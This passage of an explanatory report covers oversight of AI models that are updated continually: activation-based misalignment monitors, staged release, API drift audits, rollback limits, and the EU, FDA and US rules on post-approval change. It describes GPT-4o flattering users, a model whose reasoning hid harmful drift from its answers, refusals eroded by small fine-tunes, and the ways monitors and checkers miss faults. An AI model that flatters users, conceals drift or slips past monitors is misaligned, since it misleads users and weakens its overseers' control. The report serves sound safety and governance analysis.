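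Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked seven such directions at once, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They trained a program to use these readings to predict how often a model would give misaligned answers, and flagged a checkpoint if the prediction exceeded 6%. On 468 checkpoints from four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, this monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. A monitor based on a single persona vector for evil missed 3.7% and wrongly flagged 25.5%.

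Nearly half of those checkpoints were dangerous, which makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be in a product. If 10 of 1,000 updates were dangerous, the same error rates would produce about 10 correct alarms and 20 false ones. False alarms might be rarer in practice, since all five in the experiment came from training runs that later became dangerous.

In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, the monitor reacted at the same checkpoint as the behavioural test, and it reacted earlier in only four. It therefore mainly saves work by showing which checkpoints need full testing. It also depends heavily on calibration. It missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when training changed all the weights instead of an adapter, and it missed every dangerous checkpoint of a larger Qwen model until the researchers recalibrated it. It also failed when training started from a model that was already misaligned,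 which is a serious weakness for a service that starts each update from the previous one.

Activations can also move for harmless reasons. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 versions of a model, each fine-tuned to show a different trait. About half the length of each shift lay along a direction common to all 24, so a reading may show only that the model has been fine-tuned. Nghiem and colleagues found that harmless training could move a model up to 72% as far as dangerous training did, although their program usually told the two apart by the pattern across the seven traits.

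Internal readings are still useful alongside behavioural tests. When Kaplan applied Nghiem and colleagues' method to his Qwen model, the readings moved steadily as the share of harmful advice grew, even while the model's reasoning kept the change from showing in its answers.

Developers can also limit drift during training. *Objective Matters* (2026) used personality questions to test a Llama model with 8 billion weights after training on school mathematics. It found virtually no drift when the training included a KL penalty. But most other methods caused only modest shifts, so this was an easy test.

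### Staged release and live monitoring

In a staged release, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users before everyone else. Lonkar also suggests limiting which tools it can use and how many actions it can take. The clinic's assistant might draft letters during the trial but send none without a receptionist's approval. This stage catches faults that appear only with real software and requests, and limits how many people they affect.

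Rare faults can still get through. If a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations, a trial of 5,000 has a 61% chance of missing it. Some harms also appear only after the trial ends. If the assistant books the wrong doctor, the mistake may go unnoticed until the patient arrives the following week. Lonkar requires the version on trial to stay fixed, which is difficult for a company that replaces its model every five hours.

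A staged release also misses flaws that users enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery. If the comparison group uses the previous version, the trial can miss a gradual decline, just as a regression test can. A developer could keep a small group of users on the anchor, but they wouldn't get any improvements.

After full release, the developer can monitor errors, complaints and how often the model refuses or edits. This can reveal problems that nobody wrote a test for, as it did with Composer, but only if they affect something the company measures. These figures also change when the users change. If more nurses start asking about overdoses, refusals may rise even though the model is the same. Running the fixed tests on the live service helps to distinguish changes in the model from changes in its users.

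Small changes are easier to detect if the developer adds them up. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) does this in a simulation with a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum). In the earlier example, the developer might ignore the first 0.25 points of each release's excess over the original 2% failure rate and add up the rest. Without random variation, an alarm set at a total of 2 points would sound at the fourteenth release, after about three days.

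### Audits from outside

Companies that build on a hosted model, and researchers who test one, usually can't see its weights or release records. The provider may replace the model behind a name, which *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) calls product drift, or keep the model and change how it runs, which the paper calls version drift.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheap way to detect both. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the probabilities of the most likely replies. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers average several samples and test whether the average has shifted by more than chance would explain.

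On 290 deliberately altered models, the new method scored 0.915 and repeated multiple-choice tests scored 0.878, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A year of hourly checks would cost about $0.14 with the new method and $332 with the multiple-choice tests. The new method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but adapter training was much harder to detect.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 hosted services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 involved open models, whose users might expect the weights to stay the same. None involved the 19 OpenAI services. No provider confirmed a particular change, and the method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware.

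It also needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the services on OpenRouter, a large gateway, provided. These probabilities also help an attacker recover private text by comparing two versions of a model, so a provider that withholds them protects its users' data but makes its updates harder to audit. *You've Changed* (2025) avoids the need for probabilities by comparing large samples of ordinary text.

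An auditor can't be sure which system they tested from the model name, even if it includes a date. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names for two months and recorded the code that OpenAI returned to identify the configuration. Each name produced between 37 and 223 different codes. OpenAI does not document exactly what the codes mean, and many may reflect different servers. The results show that the codes can't identify a stable system, but not that the weights changed.

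A model's behaviour can still appear to change under the same dated name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports opposite results from the same experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o, run eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but a change in the surrounding software could also explain the difference. Anthropic promises in its documentation, quoted in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. Outsiders can check such a promise only indirectly, through audits like these.

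### What rollback cannot undo

To roll back an update, the developer needs the old checkpoint and everything that worked with it, including the system prompt, the tools and the format of stored memories. The developer also has to choose how far back to go. The system in *The Frontier Must Grow* returns to the release from which the current one was trained. That works after a sudden failure, but in the example of gradual decline it would recover only 0.05 of the 5 points lost. Returning to the anchor would recover all 5 points but lose every later improvement, and the anchor may contain data that a user has since asked to have deleted.

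Anything a flawed version saved outside its weights remains after the developer restores the old weights. If the flawed version saved a wrong note about a patient, the restored version will read the same note. *Context Scaling* (2026) recommends separate records for rolling back memories and weights. Users' reactions to the flawed version also remain in the feedback store, and unless the developer removes them, the next update may reintroduce the fault.

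Rolling back an update can't undo a privacy leak. If the assistant has shown Mrs Adeyemi's appointment to a stranger, the stranger will still know about it after the rollback. Anyone who recorded the leaking version's probabilities can still compare them with those of other versions.

It also does not reverse actions the assistant has already taken. If an assistant has sent 300 people letters with the wrong appointment date, the clinic must write to them all again. Lonkar advises developers to identify irreversible actions before release and restrict them more tightly. For other actions, developers can prepare compensating steps, such as cancelling a booking.

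People may also have acted on a flawed version's advice or come to depend on its manner. Rolling back GPT-4o did not undo any impulsive decisions it had encouraged users to make. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and the company restored the older model for paying customers within days. Although this was a planned replacement rather than a rollback, it shows that users may resist losing behaviour a developer wants to withdraw.

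## Rules for systems that change after approval

Approvals, documentation and audits describe a model as it was when someone examined it. A company that updates its model every five hours, as Cursor does, could replace it 67 times during a two-week outside evaluation. The evaluators' report may then be accurate only for a version that is no longer in use.

Users have a similar problem on a smaller scale. If the clinic's receptionist makes the same request in March and April and gets two different letters, she can't tell whether an update caused the difference. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) use the title term for cases where users may not understand why the same input now produces a different output.

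Lawmakers have tried two main solutions. Some rules let a developer describe future changes and have them all assessed together. Others require a new assessment or report after a sufficiently large change, so someone has to set the threshold.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems, such as those that score people's creditworthiness or rank emergency patients. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider does this check itself. A lender in the EU is a better example here than the clinic, because the Act doesn't apply in Britain and an assistant that only writes appointment letters would probably not be high-risk.

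Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. Suppose a lender requires at least a 90% chance of repayment, and its model estimates 85% for applicants from one district when the true figure is 95%. Nobody from the district gets a loan, so the lender collects no repayment records that could correct the estimate. The Act leaves the choice of remedy to the provider. In this case, the lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject.

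Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider predetermined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

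The lender might write that it will retrain the model every month on repayment records, using the same method, and release a new version only if its error rate is below 5%. An update within those limits needs no new assessment. Training on applicants' chats with customer service would be a change the lender did not describe, and would need a new assessment if it affected compliance. The same should apply if the lender retrains as planned but releases a version with an error rate of 8%, because Article 43(4) covers the system's performance as well as the method.

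*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that continued learning may count as a substantial modification if the provider neither foresaw nor tested it. It also argues that providers must document how human overseers' actions influence the learning. An overseer's decision is also a form of user feedback. If a tired loan officer approves whatever the model suggests, the next update may train the model to treat those suggestions as correct.

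It is unclear how precise the description of future changes has to be. A description such as "The system will learn from its users" covers almost any change, so accepting it would make the exemption meaningless. Article 96 requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification, but the draft it issued in May 2026 covers only which systems count as high-risk. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that guidance on the duties will follow.

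A provider can specify future changes precisely by keeping the model's weights fixed. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) proposes a credit system that works this way. Only the software around the model, such as its instructions and tools, can change, using parts from a fixed library and a fixed rule for accepting each edit. The provider can therefore describe, before release, every version the system could reach. However, the model itself learns nothing from its users, and the paper's simulation did not include a model.

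The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems throughout their lifetime. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced by AI Act Explorer, one purpose is to deal more quickly with risks from systems that continue to learn. Providers must report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of fundamental rights. A gradual fall in the quality of loan decisions might never produce a reportable incident, so the provider has to detect it through its own measurements.

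None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act to postpone them. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

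Under Article 111, most systems already on the market by then are exempt from these duties unless their design later changes significantly. Critics complain that this encourages companies to launch before the deadline, according to HumanXAI (2026), a small commentary site. The exemption is harder to apply to a system that keeps learning. A lender that launches a system in November 2027 and updates it weekly will release more than 50 new versions within a year, and perhaps none of them will change the design significantly on its own.

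### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which cover the models behind the large chat services. Providers must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission enforces them with fines from 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

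The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat all later development by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The provider must keep the documentation up to date, but no amount of training on user feedback creates a new model or restarts the lifecycle. The guidelines are not binding, though the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

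A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Its duties then cover only the modification. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to the law firm Freshfields.

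Training on feedback will rarely reach that threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a company that updates a model of 100 billion weights on a billion tokens uses about 6 × 10²⁰ operations per update. If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the company would need about 5,600 such updates to exceed a third of that amount. At one update every five hours, this would take more than three years. The FAQ does not say whether successive updates count together.

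Compute is also a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Guo and colleagues severely weakened a Llama model's refusals by training it on only 100 harmless examples. Meta had trained that model on about 15 trillion tokens, so training on 100 short examples uses far less than a millionth of the compute needed to reach the Commission's threshold. The threshold spares thousands of small companies from documenting a model they did not build, but it would not identify the modifications most likely to make a model unsafe.

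The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply, comes closer to testing for changes in behaviour. Under Measure 7.6, providers of systemic-risk models should update their safety report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has access to more tools. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that if a company judges each small change in isolation, none may count as material, even though together they make the model much more capable. The paper is about models that companies use internally, where no customers demand a stable version, but a public product that changes every few hours has the same problem. Providers should also write a new report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, which limits how long small changes can accumulate unreported.

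### Change plans for American medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for approving changes in advance. A December 2022 law allows it to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), divides a plan into three parts.

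The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It also covers how often updates will happen, whether every device will get the same update, and whether software or people will apply them. The modification protocol sets out which data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain and test the model, what results the new version must achieve, and how users will learn of the change. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

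The FDA's 2024 edition of the guidance illustrates this with invented devices. One is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient's vital signs become unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a set margin of the original device's.

The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original device detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is 2 percentage points. The retrained model has far fewer false alarms and still detects 90% of emergencies in the test data. If the test contained 400 emergencies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87.1% to 92.9%. Because the true figure could be below 88%, the manufacturer can't release the update. With 1,000 emergencies, the interval runs from 88.1% to 91.9%, so the update passes. The manufacturer always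 compares the retrained model with the original device, not the latest version.

In the FDA's second scenario, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer must submit a new application. The guidance applies the same reasoning to other devices.

| Device | Planned change | What the manufacturer did | New application needed? |
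|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm software | Fewer false alarms | Retrained and met the targets | No |
| Alarm software | Fewer false alarms | Claimed that the model also predicts emergencies | Yes |
| Skin lesion software | Use with more phones and tablets | Added two phones that meet the plan's camera requirements | No |
| Skin lesion software | Use with more phones and tablets | Added a heat-sensing camera | Yes |
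| Skin lesion software | Use with more phones and tablets | Offered the software directly to patients | Yes |
| Ventilator software | Better settings for one group of patients | Retrained as planned, but tested against a different standard from the one in the plan | Yes |

The last row shows that a manufacturer must follow the plan's method as well as meet its goal. A manufacturer that departs from the plan can face seizure of the device or a court order.

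Some manufacturers use these plans, but most devices don't have one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had a plan. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. The agency had made 1,614 authorisations of AI devices by June 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

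It is unclear whether any authorised device learns continuously. The guidance covers devices whose software applies changes to the model automatically, and advises manufacturers to set boundaries for them, but it gives no real example of such a device. Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease, was updated under a plan, but its model is locked, meaning it doesn't change between releases. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the retrained version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). It also had to do no worse than the previous version on subgroups of patients.

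Such plans suit a device with one purpose and a measurable result. The FDA recommends listing a limited number of specific changes, each linked to its own test. Cursor's Tab model might fit, since it has one task and the company can measure how often programmers accept its suggestions. A chat assistant that learns from thumbs-up votes would be much harder to cover, because one update can affect the letters it writes, its arithmetic and its answers about drug doses, and nobody can list all its uses. Its developer could still commit to a fixed procedure and minimum test scores, but these would guarantee only what the tests cover.

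### State laws, company policies and NIST

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize in the report their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

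The law does not define a substantial modification. It requires these larger developers to explain, in a published safety framework, how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a report. Each company can therefore choose a test that fits its release cycle, and outsiders can at least criticise the choice. But a company could write a test that its frequent small updates never meet.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, so it probably leaves developers similar discretion over modified models. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

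Some companies have set their own triggers for reassessing models. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy required a full reassessment when a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, or when six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a new review if the company changes how it deploys a model so significantly that its earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

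A time limit is simple and catches small changes that add up, which testing each change separately can miss. But a system updated every five hours would go through more than 400 releases in three months. The policies are also voluntary, and companies can rewrite them, as Anthropic did in February 2026. They focus on severe dangers such as help with biological weapons, so an update that made an assistant flatter its users could be released without setting off any of the triggers.

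The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) also covers ordinary failures. It recommends monitoring how a system behaves in use, and having plans to collect users' views, respond to incidents, recover from failures and manage changes. The framework is voluntary and does not specify how much a model may change before it needs re-evaluation. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* similarly found no template in American financial supervision for controlling changes in AI agents, and notes that existing guidance assumes that models change in separate versions.

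### Drift bounds

In a January 2026 article, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that evaluations of learning systems expire, and that evaluators should state how long their results remain valid. Its example is an imaginary coding assistant that refuses to help attack software. Some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it gradually learns to give in when they say this, although nobody set out to attack the assistant. The Initiative suggests drift bounds, update logs, separating stable and learning parts, and continuous certification, but says that nobody has fully developed these ideas.

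A drift bound sets how far a model in use may move from the version that evaluators tested before it must be evaluated again. Choosing what to measure is difficult. *RADE* counts the requests that now get a different kind of response. This count is easy to calculate, but it includes repaired faults as well as new ones. *RADE* therefore recommends using it to find requests that need inspection, not as proof of failure.

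A single limit on this count could also miss the most serious changes. Suppose a test set has 10,000 requests, 50 of them dangerous, and the limit is 1%. If a model went from refusing all 50 to refusing none, and otherwise behaved as before, its behaviour would have changed on only 0.5% of requests, which is within the limit. Kaplan found a real case in which an overall score would have missed drift concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour.

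Separate bounds for refusals, accuracy, flattery and privacy leaks would work better, especially if they apply only to changes for the worse. The FDA's alarm example shows that a regulator can enforce such a bound when there is one clear measure of harm. For a general assistant, someone would have to choose dozens of measures, and the model could still drift in ways that none of them covers.

### Update logs

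A log of updates would record what each new version learned from, how it performed in tests and when it was in service. This is the most practical of the four ideas, because a developer that can roll back an update must already keep much of this information. *Context Scaling* recommends that incident records also identify what preceded a harmful decision, such as a retrieved passage, a stored memory, a policy change or a model update.

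The log would be more useful if it recorded a fingerprint of the weights that produced each answer, as *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* proposes for credit decisions. An investigator could then find the exact checkpoint, which isn't possible with the model names that Ristea and Mavroudis tested. Releasing a version every five hours produces about 1,750 checkpoints a year. For a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, storing them all takes about 28 terabytes, which is affordable. For a model with a trillion weights, it takes 3,500 terabytes, so a developer might keep every tenth checkpoint and the data needed to recreate the rest.

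If a fault appeared during the year and then persisted, an investigator could find the update responsible in about 11 tests by repeatedly testing the middle checkpoint of the remaining range. Finding which feedback caused the fault is much harder, because the developer would have to retrain without the suspected examples and compare the results. The log contains or links to users' conversations, so deletion requests apply to it too.

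### Separating stable and learning parts

The third proposal is to keep the parts of a model that produce safe behaviour fixed while other parts learn. Current models have no such division, as the Oxford initiative acknowledges.

Training an adapter keeps all the original weights fixed, but the adapter can still override refusals, as it did in Guo and colleagues' Llama model.

A developer could instead have a separate, fixed model check the learning model's answers before users see them. Updates to the learning model can't weaken the checker, and an auditor's report on the checker stays valid until the developer replaces it. But the checker will catch only the harms it can recognise from an answer. It might block instructions for making a weapon, but it can't detect a false booking confirmation unless it has access to the booking system. The learning model may also drift towards harmful answers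 that the checker misses, particularly if users reward them.

### Continuous certification

Under continuous certification, regulators would monitor a system's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a paper on AI models that predict how an environment will respond to actions, supports the reasoning behind this approach. It warns that one successful update is not evidence of lasting safety, and that machines at many sites can fail together if they share a checkpoint. It also recommends deciding in advance who can approve a version and who can order a rollback.

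Reviewing every checkpoint would overwhelm a regulator. If each of 1,750 checkpoints a year took one person a day, a single product would need about eight full-time reviewers. Random checks take less work but can miss faults. If 5% of checkpoints have a serious fault, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one faulty checkpoint (1 − 0.95²⁰). The regulator's test questions would also have to stay out of the feedback that trains the model.

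More realistically, the regulator could approve the update procedure in advance, receive the test results automatically and check a sample itself. This would combine an FDA-style plan with continuing access to the system. However, the regulator would have to trust the developer's tests, and OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery.

### The case for existing rules

There is a good argument that none of this is needed yet. The Oxford initiative itself says the most advanced models still change in separate, controlled releases, and it expects continual learning at scale to take some time. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, which makes it risky to keep changing a model's weights. As long as a model stays fixed between releases, evaluators can test each version, and the results hold until the next one. New duties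 would then add costs without solving a current problem.

Cursor's practice only partly contradicts this. Each of its checkpoints is a fixed version that the company tests before release, so a law that refers to versions can apply to it. But no outside evaluator could finish a thorough assessment in five hours, and few of these updates would look substantial on their own. Cursor is also a single company with a specialised product. A code editor is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, and its users can often see when its suggestions fail.

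The faulty GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a harder case for those who think existing rules are enough, because it was an ordinary, separate release. Neither the EU's rules for general-purpose models nor California's SB 53 applied at the time. If they had, the Commission's guidelines would have treated the update as part of the same model's lifecycle, and SB 53 would have left OpenAI to decide whether the modification was substantial. A separate release gives a regulator a definite version to test, but this helps only if a rule requires someone to test it.
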